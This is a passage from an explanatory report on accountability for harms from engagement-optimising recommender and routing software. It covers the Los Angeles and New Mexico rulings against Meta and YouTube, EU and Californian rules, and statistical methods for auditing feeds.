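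The market argument is a good one where customers know the risks. But Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8% and that parents had no way of knowing it. Parents could easily have relied on a tool that almost no teenager used. People who underestimate a risk also won't pay to avoid it. Spier and Van Loo accept the market argument for mature industries with informed customers and open business practices, but they don't think social media qualifies.

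Counting every household also changes the comparison between what parents and the company would have to do. If taking the phone away means five minutes of argument a night, that is about 30 hours a year per household, or 30 million hours across a million households. The company could instead change a default setting once. It would lose advertising revenue, but teenagers who would rather have slept would be no worse off for watching less.

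A father who ignores his child's exhaustion for months deserves some of the blame, because parents have duties to their own children. The company is still responsible for the setting it chose for millions of others.

### What to write down before launch

A company can prevent some of this confusion by settling who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A one-page responsibility record can hold the answers. This one is for an invented video feed:

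| Entry | What the company writes | Named owner | When to reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Minutes watched, plus a weight on replies | Ruth Hale, head of feed | Any change to the formula |
| Omission: sleep | 7% of teenage users are active late at night. Effect on sleep unmeasured | Omar Diaz, head of teen safety | The share reaches 8% |
| Omission: tired pupils | No data. Two schools have complained | Lena Park, head of research | A third school complains |
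| Decision to accept both omissions | Launch for six months, with notifications off from 10 p.m. | Sam Novak, chief product officer | After six months, or when either omission is reopened |

Each owner needs enough authority to change what they own. If the company names a junior analyst who can't change the formula, the analyst becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. The person who accepts an omission should be able to stop the launch. This should not be the omission's owner, because the owner has to be free to object. When an owner leaves, the company should name a successor the same day.

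The record should also include who may demand an explanation and how soon they will get one. Cooper and colleagues would let the people harmed or their representatives demand one, which here means the schools as well as the users.

The company should list the precautions it rejected, with the cost and benefit of each one separately. The Berkman Klein essay illustrates why with the example of fireproof paint. One $30 coat cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10, and a second $30 coat removes the last $10. The second coat costs three times what it saves, but a combined figure of $60 for $100 of protection would hide this.

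Managers may hesitate to write all this down after seeing Meta's documents read out in court. They can record that nobody has measured an effect, as in the entry about tired pupils, but such an entry still needs an owner and a review date.

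## How courts and regulators have assigned responsibility

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and Google should pay a young woman for harm that Instagram and YouTube had done to her as a child. It was the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents her.

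### The Los Angeles verdict

The woman, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Her lawyers blamed features that they said were meant to hook young users, such as endless feeds, videos that start by themselves, and notifications.

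K.G.M. accused the companies behind Instagram and YouTube of negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable company would take, and of failing to warn users about a danger. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Instagram. They found that Meta had been negligent in the app's "design or operation", and that it knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way. They also found that users would not realise the danger, that a reasonable company would have warned them, and that both the negligence and the lack of a warning were substantial factors in harming K.G.M. They reached the same conclusions about YouTube.

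Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. A juror could have believed much of this and still answered yes, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, in the same proportions. Meta's share of the $6 million total is $4.2 million, and the share of Google, which owns YouTube, is $1.8 million. According to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026), the jurors voted 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on the compensation and the split. Nine votes was the minimum required.

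The jurors had nowhere to record whether K.G.M. or her parents bore any responsibility, so the split is not a finding that they bore none. The *Verdict Form* for damages had lines only for Meta and YouTube, and the two figures had to add up to 100%. It had no line for K.G.M., her parents, or TikTok and Snapchat, whose owners had settled with her before the trial. California's standard form for cases where the plaintiff's own carelessness is at issue, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2003), does include a line for the plaintiff's share. The 70% therefore compares Meta with YouTube and can't be used to estimate how much of K.G.M.'s suffering came from Instagram.

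The jurors in the K.G.M. case could not consider how posts were ranked. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) notes that their instructions ruled out holding a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. The instructions reflected Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors could consider autoplay when deciding whether YouTube was liable, but not the formula that chose the next video.

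The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused both companies a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her as finding substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of Instagram's young users. In MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, a Meta spokesperson replied that K.G.M.'s legal theory was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court could still reduce or cancel the award.

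The sum is small for companies of this size, but K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. If 5,000 of those claims each won $6 million, the total would be $30 billion. Other juries may well decide differently. Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA* reports the start of a second trial, against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat.

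### A public nuisance in New Mexico

While K.G.M. sued as a user, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on behalf of the whole state, including people who have never used Instagram. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's law on unfair practices by misinforming young users about the risks. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

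Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the case without a jury. In his judgment of 6 August for New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, he found that Meta had helped to create a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. He quoted an example in which polluting a stream is a public nuisance if it kills the fish where everybody has the right to fish, but not merely because it deprives a hundred landowners of water for their fields.

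Meta had suggested comparing its platforms to a polluting factory, because the comparison implied limits on what the judge could order. Meta argued that a court can make the owner stop the emissions and repair the existing harm, but can't close the factory, obstruct production or charge the owner for unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and ruled against Meta on that basis. He treated the posts and advertisements as the factory's product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution, which spread to families, schools, hospitals and the police. Those groups are largely the non-users whom an engagement objective leaves out. The state could include in its case everyone who had to deal with the consequences, whereas K.G.M.'s lawyers had to prove harm to one user.

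A police commander testified that Meta sent about 75% of its New Mexico reports of suspected child abuse without having a person review them first, which meant the police needed a warrant to open them. He also said that most of Meta's reports were junk. Skipping this review saved Meta's staff time but took up the time of police officers and judges. Meta argued that the shortage of police was a separate cause of the exploitation, but Judge Biedscheid held that a company can't pass the consequences of its own problems on to others in this way. He ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse images from the state.

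Meta also argued that rival apps and many other hardships harm New Mexico's teenagers. Biedscheid agreed, but held that a company that contributes substantially to a nuisance is liable even if others contribute too. He drew on a California case involving several makers of lead paint. He also applied the rule that someone who injures a frail person is liable for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less.

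Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's $375 million. The fund allots $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening and assessment, and $57 million to prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid cut it to five years because the longer one would have paid for harms that don't exist yet. He also refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and he reduced the total to allow for other companies' share of the harm. The judgment gives no percentage for that reduction, so nobody can calculate from the $567 million what share of the harm he attributed to Meta.

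### Notifications, like counts and 90 hours

Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop sending push notifications to New Mexico users under 18 between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and during school hours in the academic year, with exceptions for urgent alerts and messages from the users' connections. Meta must also hide like counts from these users unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit each teenager to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. The orders last five years, but an appeal can pause them if Meta posts a bond.

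The limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day. The 1% of the state's teenagers who use Facebook most, at 290 minutes a day or more, would have to cut their use by more than a third. But a teenager who watches for two hours every night, starting at midnight, uses only 60 hours a month, well within the limit. Her phone would stop sending notifications at ten, which may help, but the 90-hour rule doesn't prevent her from opening the app herself. The software can also keep maximising engagement until she reaches the limit.

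The rules depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. A federal privacy law restricts collecting personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, which makes it harder to train software to recognise them. Biedscheid therefore largely adopted Meta's proposals on age checks, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

He agreed with Meta that parents, teachers and teenagers have a role in keeping children safe, but found that Meta had hindered them by giving them too little information. Meta must now show teenagers a banner with links to safety information at least once a week, and adults at least once a month. Few teenagers took up Instagram's optional safety tools before, so many may not follow the links, and the default settings seem likely to have more effect.

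### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could choose a different objective. He said the company could optimise for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods. The state asked Judge Biedscheid to order changes to the algorithms. He refused in three short paragraphs (171 to 173) and explained part of his reasoning in an earlier passage on addictive features.

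Biedscheid called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". If a court orders a company to give well-being more weight, neither can easily tell when the company has complied. He did accept numerical targets elsewhere, such as requiring Meta to improve its rate of detecting new abuse images by at least 5% by the end of the five years. A comparable request about the feed might have set a maximum for the share of teenagers using Instagram late at night, which Meta measured at 7.4% in 2022. The state could have avoided at least part of this objection by drafting its requests more precisely.

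Biedscheid thought that an order changing how Meta selects and displays posts would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He considered autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations the features most closely tied to content, because they directly affect how people see other users' posts. He considered notifications and like counts the least closely tied. A notification often arrives when the app is closed, and a like count doesn't change the post.

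Yet he also held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the state objected to the platform's design, not to users' posts. He therefore counted recommendations and autoplay as part of the problem, but he wouldn't order Meta to change them. He relied partly on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court let some claims go ahead after a ten-year-old died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. The court reasoned that the algorithm's choices were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't cover. But the First Amendment protects a company's own expression, so using this reasoning to defeat a Section 230 defence may strengthen a First Amendment one.

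Finally, Biedscheid thought it would be unfair to restrict only Meta, since TikTok and YouTube were not in court and would have kept their endless feeds. If teenagers had moved to those apps, Meta would have lost users and the teenagers might have been no better off. A navigation app has the same problem if it stops sending drivers down a shortcut while its rivals continue to. Biedscheid concluded that rules on such features should come from legislatures or government agencies, which can bind a whole industry.

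One of his orders does apply to the recommender. It bars Meta from ever recommending a teenager's account to an adult with no connection to the teenager, however much engagement the software predicts. He considered recommended connections between adults and teenagers the most significant cause of exploitation on the platforms. He exempted WhatsApp from all the orders because it recommends neither people nor content. He constrained whom the software can suggest but left the ranking of posts to Meta.

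According to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026), Torrez praised the ruling as historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children online. Biedscheid also denied his request for an independent monitor, again because the state had not specified what the monitor would measure or by what standard. Meta must instead report to the court twice a year.

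### Objections to holding platforms liable for design

Goldman (2026), a law professor, argues in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* that the distinction between design and content is "illusory", because a social media service consists of other people's posts and its features are editorial decisions about how to present them. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) makes the same argument by imagining an Instagram where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would get hooked on it, however smoothly one video followed another, so the article concludes that the harm must come from what people post. It also warns that if courts treat the arrangement of posts as product design, Section 230 will no longer protect small forums either, since every website has to put posts in some order.

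The paint example shows that autoplay needs something worth watching, but autoplay can still have an effect of its own. If the same videos keep people watching for an hour with autoplay and forty minutes without it, the feature accounts for the extra twenty minutes, which a company could measure with an A/B test. The argument is much stronger for ranking, because a formula can't rank posts without preferring some to others. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* takes a similar middle position. It supports strict limits on government attempts to control which legal content platforms recommend, but rejects the idea that every app design decision is a protected editorial one.

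Critics also doubt that anyone can trace one person's illness to an app. Goldman writes that K.G.M.'s life was full of trauma and that some evidence showed social media had helped her cope with it. He expects that most of the other plaintiffs have suffered trauma too. Population figures can't settle the cause of an individual case. Even if the New Mexico estimate were right and 21% of teenagers with a mental health concern had it because of social media, a randomly chosen teenager from that group would more likely than not have had the concern anyway. K.G.M.'s case is stronger because she was far from a typical user, but jurors still had to judge what caused one person's illness, which no experiment could check. A claim on behalf of a whole state avoids that problem but depends more heavily on the disputed statistics.

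Others object to the idea of addiction. Calvert quotes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that television series and novels use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading. This is a fair objection to any rule that punishes a company simply for holding people's attention. The Los Angeles jurors had to find more, including that the companies knew or should have known of a danger to minors.

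Goldman also objects that if platforms redesign their services because of these verdicts, the changes will affect everybody, including communities that rely on social media and had no say in the trial. A lawsuit, like a software objective, can leave out people it affects. This criticism applies more to the Los Angeles case than to the New Mexico one, where Biedscheid considered the benefits to families, small businesses and marginalised groups and gave them as a reason for restraint.

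### Rules for a whole industry

A statute can bind every competitor at once. California passed such a law in 2024, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which bars platforms from giving a child an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term broadly means a feed that selects or ranks other people's posts using information about the child or the child's device. Platforms may still show posts in date order from accounts the child has chosen to follow. The law takes away the personal data that an engagement objective needs to work well, without telling companies what to maximise.

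NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of the law in place for the time being but blocked the requirement to hide like counts by default. Less than a year later, Judge Biedscheid ordered a similar measure in New Mexico, reasoning that like counts have little to do with content. Companies therefore can't yet be sure which features courts will treat as speech. Courts were still issuing rulings on California's law in August 2026.

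The European Union instead imposes a duty that applies before anyone proves an injury. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their design every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being. Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them, and the law lists adapting the recommender system as one possible step. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

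The duty had an early test in 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU, and that August the Commission made the commitment legally binding. The case was resolved quickly, but it removed only an optional feature and left TikTok's main feed unchanged.

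In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's main feed. It said that the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations were addictive, and that TikTok had not properly assessed their potential harm. It also said that the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent in the app at night and how often people opened it, and that users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily. The possible remedies it listed included effective breaks, including at night, and changes to the recommender system. TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform false and said it would challenge the findings.

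A company that receives preliminary findings can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid blue ticks, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. That case therefore didn't test the rules on addictive design.

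The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with harms that a system's objectives leave out better than American negligence law does. Its list of risks covers effects on non-users, and a company can break the rules by failing to look for a harm, even if nobody can yet say how large the harm is. Companies therefore gain much less by not knowing about harms. But the DSA doesn't compensate anyone who is injured, and its requirement that companies take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks is hardly more precise than the requests Biedscheid rejected as vague. The European Commission has to define the phrase case by case, and companies can challenge each decision in court.

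### Through traffic, collapsed bridges and couriers

Few laws deal with what a navigation app may recommend. One of the most direct is part of France's 2021 climate law. It requires navigation services to tell users about low-emission zones and restrictions on heavy lorries, and to rank suggested routes by environmental impact. It also bars them from "exclusively" favouring the mass use of minor roads that aren't meant for heavy through traffic.

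The word "exclusively" weakens that rule considerably. A company whose app listed the main road alongside the shortcut could argue that it had complied, even if nearly every driver chose the shortcut. The rule on ranking changes the software more, because it adds a second measure to travel time. But the shorter route through a village may burn less fuel, so ranking by emissions could send more cars past people's homes. The mayor of Trémuson, the small town beside a busy expressway, would gain more from a rule about the number of cars.

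Most American lawsuits over routes have concerned directions that endangered the person following them. Lauren Rosenberg sued Google in Utah after a car hit her while she was following its walking directions along a highway. A judge dismissed her claim against Google in 2011, holding that the company owed her no legal duty. In 2023, the family of Philip Paxson sued Google in North Carolina. He had died after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. The family alleged that people had told Google the bridge was gone and that its map still showed the road as passable. If that is true, the knowledge test counts heavily against Google, because correcting the map would have cost very little.

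Both suits are about software failing at its own objective, since a route that ends in a river doesn't get the driver to the destination. Residents of a side street have a harder case, because the app sends cars onto streets they may lawfully use. A town could try New Mexico's argument and claim that the app interferes with the public's right to use the town's streets. It would have to show that the app contributed substantially to the traffic, and the companies hold most of the journey records that could prove this.

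*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which Biedscheid cited, concerned a Snapchat filter that recorded a user's speed and a reward system that encouraged users to pursue achievements without knowing what they were. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a claim that this design encouraged dangerous behaviour. A courier's lawyer could make a comparable argument about a deadline that the courier can meet only by running red lights.

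Couriers in the EU may be able to rely on the Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. It requires delivery and ride-hailing platforms to tell workers which main factors their automated systems take into account and how much each one matters. Platforms must also assess the systems for risks of accidents and psychological strain, and may not use them in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health. A company whose software tightens deadlines whenever riders speed up might therefore have to change the software's objective, for instance by adding a minimum time for each kilometre.

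The directive's health and safety rules cover only platform workers with an employment relationship, and many couriers are officially self-employed. The directive therefore presumes that a courier is an employee if the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs him, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National laws decide which facts are enough, so protection may differ a good deal between couriers doing the same job in different countries. The directive also doesn't directly protect pedestrians injured by hurrying couriers.

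### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help an injured pedestrian in some cases. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or a remote server and whether or not the user pays for it. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless.

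Fault can be hard to trace when many people have worked on the software. Under a negligence rule, a driver whom an app directs onto a collapsed bridge may have to find out who at the company ignored reports of the collapse. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, she needs to show instead that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the company defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A live traffic data service can count as part of the product too, so a navigation company and its data supplier may both be liable for the full loss.

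The directive covers death, physical injury, damage to property, loss of personal data files and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A teenager with a diagnosed anxiety disorder might therefore try to sue over a feed, but she would face serious obstacles. The directive doesn't treat the content of media files as a product, so the company would probably argue, as companies have in America, that the posts caused the harm. She would also need to persuade a court that a feed working as its designers intended was defective. No court has yet had the chance to decide that question under the new rules.

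The directive provides no compensation for most harms to non-users. A cyclist can claim if a defective route planner leads to her injury, even if she has never used it. But a resident can't claim for a ten-minute delay in her driveway, or for a noisy street, unless the noise has caused an illness that a doctor can diagnose.

| Rule or ruling | Whom it holds responsible | For what | Does it reach the objective? |
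|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, under appeal | Meta (70%) and YouTube (30%) | Negligent design or operation, and failure to warn | No. The jurors could not count recommendations of other people's posts |
| New Mexico judgment | Meta | Contributing to a public nuisance | No, but Meta may not recommend teenagers' accounts to unconnected adults |
| California's law on addictive feeds, under challenge | Platforms with users who are minors | Personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Partly. It removes personal data from the ranking but sets no new goal |
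| Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes. Reducing a risk can mean changing the recommender |
| French rules on navigation | Navigation services | Leaving out environmental information, or exclusively favouring unsuitable minor roads | Partly. Services must also rank routes by environmental impact |
| Platform Work Directive | Delivery, ride-hailing and other labour platforms | Automated systems that put undue pressure on workers or endanger them | Yes, for workers with an employment relationship |
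| Product Liability Directive | Makers of software and its components | Injury, property damage, data loss and diagnosed psychological harm from a defect | Only indirectly, by making harm expensive |

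## Auditing the system

Judge Biedscheid refused New Mexico an independent monitor for Meta because the state had not specified what the monitor would measure or by what standard. An audit is a structured check of what a system does, and it also fails if nobody first writes down the question it should answer. A good audit question specifies what the software optimises, what results, for whom, and compared with what alternative.

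An audit question is more useful if it names the system's objective and an alternative to compare it with, as well as the result and the people affected. An auditor could ask, "This feed maximises time spent. Of the first 50 videos it shows to a new account registered to a 14-year-old, what share promote extreme dieting, and is that share higher than with personalisation switched off?" "Does this app show teenagers harmful videos?" covers only the result and the people. The answer is yes for any large video service, which doesn't help anyone decide whether the ranking is to blame. In the European Union, the alternative already exists, because very large platforms must offer a recommender that isn't based on profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

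An audit can reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on what it is compared with. If 12% of the videos in a feed are harmful, the feed looks worse than an unpersonalised feed with 10%, but better than its own version from last year with 15%.

### Scripted test accounts

An auditor who has no help from the company can create fake accounts, which researchers call sock puppets, and have a program use them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok shows advertising to minors, describes the usual steps. The auditor chooses a question, writes scenarios that specify a type of user and a series of actions, has bots or people carry them out, and records what the platform recommends. For example, a scenario might specify a 14-year-old who watches every fitness video to the end and skips everything else.

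An auditor who controls everything an account does can change one thing at a time. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested the controls in TikTok's app this way. The researchers let an account build up a history, cloned it, and used different controls on the copies. If an auditor presses "Not interested" on one copy but not on another, any later difference between their feeds comes from the button or from chance. Comparing the second copy with a third, also without the button press, would show how much chance contributes. The researchers warn that a control can have a detectable effect and still do much less than users expect.

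Test accounts are well suited to investigating complaints about "rabbit holes", in which a feed shows more and more sad videos to someone who takes an interest in one. (The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding of this kind in November 2026.) Test accounts can reveal what the feed shows someone who behaves as the accounts are scripted to, but not how many people behave that way or how the videos affect them.

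The typical error in an audit is to script an account that doesn't behave like a real person. A bot that watches for 20 hours a day and gives every video exactly 30 seconds may get a feed unlike any real teenager's. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, tried to avoid this by combining a survey of 683 adolescents with simulated teenage accounts. Over six months the researchers analysed 186,727 videos and classed 6.11% of them as potentially harmful to teenagers.

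A program classified the videos, and it can make mistakes. In tests it classified 94.29% of videos correctly, and 96.41% of those it flagged were harmful, but these scores depend on the mix of videos in the test. If half the test videos were harmful, the scores would mean that the program catches 92% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 3.4% of harmless ones. Nearly all videos in a real feed are harmless, so at those rates the program would flag the reported 6.11% even if only about 3% were harmful, and fewer than half of its flags would be right. An auditor can estimate the true share by having people check a random sample of videos from the feed, both flagged and unflagged.

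### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new ranking formula has raised the share of harmful recommendations from 10% to 12%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. She also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of recommendations she needs from each version of the feed is

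n = 2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,830

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The bracket measures how much individual recommendations vary, and 0.02 is the rise she wants to detect.

The formula assumes that recommendations are independent, but an account that gets one dieting video is likely to get another. If the correlation within accounts is 0.05 and she collects 50 recommendations from each, she has to multiply the total by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, which gives about 13,200 recommendations, or 265 accounts, for each version.

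| Recommendations per account | Recommendations per version | Accounts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,830 | 3,830 |
| 10 | 5,560 | 556 |
| 50 | 13,200 | 265 |
| 500 | 99,500 | 199 |

Scrolling for longer on each account soon stops helping. Even with unlimited recommendations from each account, she would need about 192 accounts per version. The correlation is a guess until she runs a small pilot, and the number of accounts depends heavily on it. If it were 0.20, she would need 828 accounts per version at 50 recommendations each.

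An auditor who overlooks the correlation might run 77 accounts per version, collect 3,850 recommendations from each group and think she had enough. With a correct analysis, she would have about a 33% chance of detecting the rise. If she also ignored the correlation in her analysis, she would raise a false alarm 29% of the time instead of 5%. A classifier with the error rates from the previous example would shrink the measured difference between the two feeds, raising the number of accounts needed from 265 to about 390.

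She should run both groups at the same time, because the system may change during the audit. X changed its weight on "not interested" four times between late September and early December 2026. If she had tested one type of account in September and another in November, she could not have separated the effect of the account type from that of the new weights. Results also go out of date. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites an earlier study that re-examined audits of TikTok and reported that they were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. As a precaution, she can keep a few accounts running the same script every week, so that a sudden shift in their feeds reveals a change in the software.

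Companies can also remove the tools an audit depends on. Researchers audited YouTube many times because its programming interface let them follow recommendations from video to video. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube no longer offers this feature.

### Data from real users

In a data donation, users download the records a platform holds about them and give a copy to researchers. These records capture the behaviour of real people, which a scripted test account has to invent. They may show that a pupil watched videos until two in the morning on a school night, which no test account can establish, but they can't show what she would have done with a different feed. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes data donation as a fragmented and largely retrospective process that needs standard formats and ways for people to donate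 continuously.

Errors in data donation studies usually arise because donors choose whether to take part. If the 7.4% of teenagers on Instagram who used it late at night were half as likely as others to donate their records, a donation study of the same population would produce an estimate of 3.8%. Weighting the donors by age and sex wouldn't correct this, because teenagers' reluctance to donate would depend on the behaviour being studied.

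A browser extension can record and reorder a feed as it arrives, so researchers can run an experiment without the platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did this on Facebook, X and Reddit. When a participant opened one of the sites, the extension fetched the first 50 to 100 posts or comments and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server ran one of five alternative ranking methods and returned the altered feed, which could include added posts. The researchers assigned a seventh of the participants to each method and two sevenths to an unaltered feed.

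Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Losing 45% of participants could bias the comparison if people left for different reasons in different groups. For example, if one method made the feed dull and this led impatient people to remove the extension, those who remained would be more patient than the comparison group, and the method would look better than it is. An auditor should therefore compare how many people leave each group, and who they are, before looking at any other result.

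The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, because the extension works in a desktop browser. The method is therefore poorly suited to studying teenagers who watch videos on their phones. *Outer Limits* (2026), which presents a way to alter what participants see on Reddit, points out another limit of reordering feeds. Each participant's feed contains different posts, and researchers don't control the wording of any of them. The method also has a downside for people outside the study, since a Facebook feed includes posts by friends who never agreed to share them with a university.

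### Code, internal documents and experiment logs

Published code shows what the software optimises. X's code, for example, lists the actions the formula predicts, and the formula has no term for sleep. The most common error is to read the weights as values, as people did when they claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Mick's thread, which tracks X's weights from release to release, is probably the closest thing to a continuing public audit of a feed in 2026, but it can't establish what runs on X's servers or how the feed affects people.

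An auditor can partly check X's published code by comparing it with what test accounts see. The code halves the credit for a second post by the same author, so if test accounts regularly saw five posts in a row by one person, X would need to explain the discrepancy. A feed without such runs would be consistent with the code, but many other formulas would produce the same pattern.

Internal documents show what a company measured and what its staff concluded. The New Mexico judgment of August 2026 is the fullest recent example. Meta's staff had checked which accounts Instagram suggested to adults the staff had classed as groomers, which outsiders could hardly have done. The typical error with such documents is selection, because lawyers for each side pick the pages that help their case, and a single employee's remark in a chat can look like company policy. An auditor with access to the full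 set should ask for every analysis of a given harm, including the ones that found nothing. Documents also omit harms that nobody at the company thought to measure.

Experiment logs are the best evidence of cause, because the company has already assigned users to different versions at random. Most A/B tests are too short to detect slow harms, so the most useful logs come from a holdout, a group the company keeps on the old version for months or years. In the earlier example, five teams each added three minutes to teenagers' use after midnight, and each change passed on its own. A comparison with teenagers who received none of the five changes would show the full fifteen-minute increase.

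On a social network, a holdout will usually understate the effect of a change, because people in the holdout still see posts by people who write for the new formula and still talk to friends whose habits have changed. Google's trial in ten cities, which Arora and Kreidieh described in July 2026, reduced this problem by switching whole cities between versions. A holdout also can't reveal an effect the company doesn't record, such as a pupil falling asleep in class.

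Outsiders rarely see such logs. Platforms constantly run experiments to improve engagement and advertising, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) finds that they seldom give academics the same ability. Exceptions include Meta's studies of the 2020 election, work with Twitter on offensive posts, and tests of moderation tools with Reddit. Each depended on the company's willingness to take part.

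### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires each very large platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company hires the auditor, often a big accounting firm, but the law forbids a fee that depends on the result. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, such as assessing systemic risks, reducing them, and offering a feed without profiling. The companies then publish the audit reports and their own risk assessments.

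The reports are a gain for outsiders, who had nothing comparable before. But Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, published on 1 December, call them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a public library that lets people search the reports with an AI assistant and find the page a passage came from.

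*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed how auditors examined recommenders in the first round of audits. The DSA requires that users be able to change a recommender's main settings where it offers several options. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY reported changing the options, comparing the recommendations before and after, and finding a difference. The reports on Facebook and Instagram used nearly identical methods and reached nearly identical conclusions, although people use the two apps differently. According to the paper, the auditors also overlooked how users experience the controls, and a check at a single moment may miss wider effects.

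EY's check was worth doing because it would have caught a switch that did nothing. But a company can pass it even if the switch makes almost no difference to users overall. Suppose 12% of the videos in the default feed and 10% of those in the alternative are harmful, and 2% of users choose the alternative. The switch then cuts the average user's exposure from 12% to 11.96%. An auditor who confirms that the switch works has checked that the company offers a required option, but hasn't learned what the default feed maximises or how it affects the other 98% of users.

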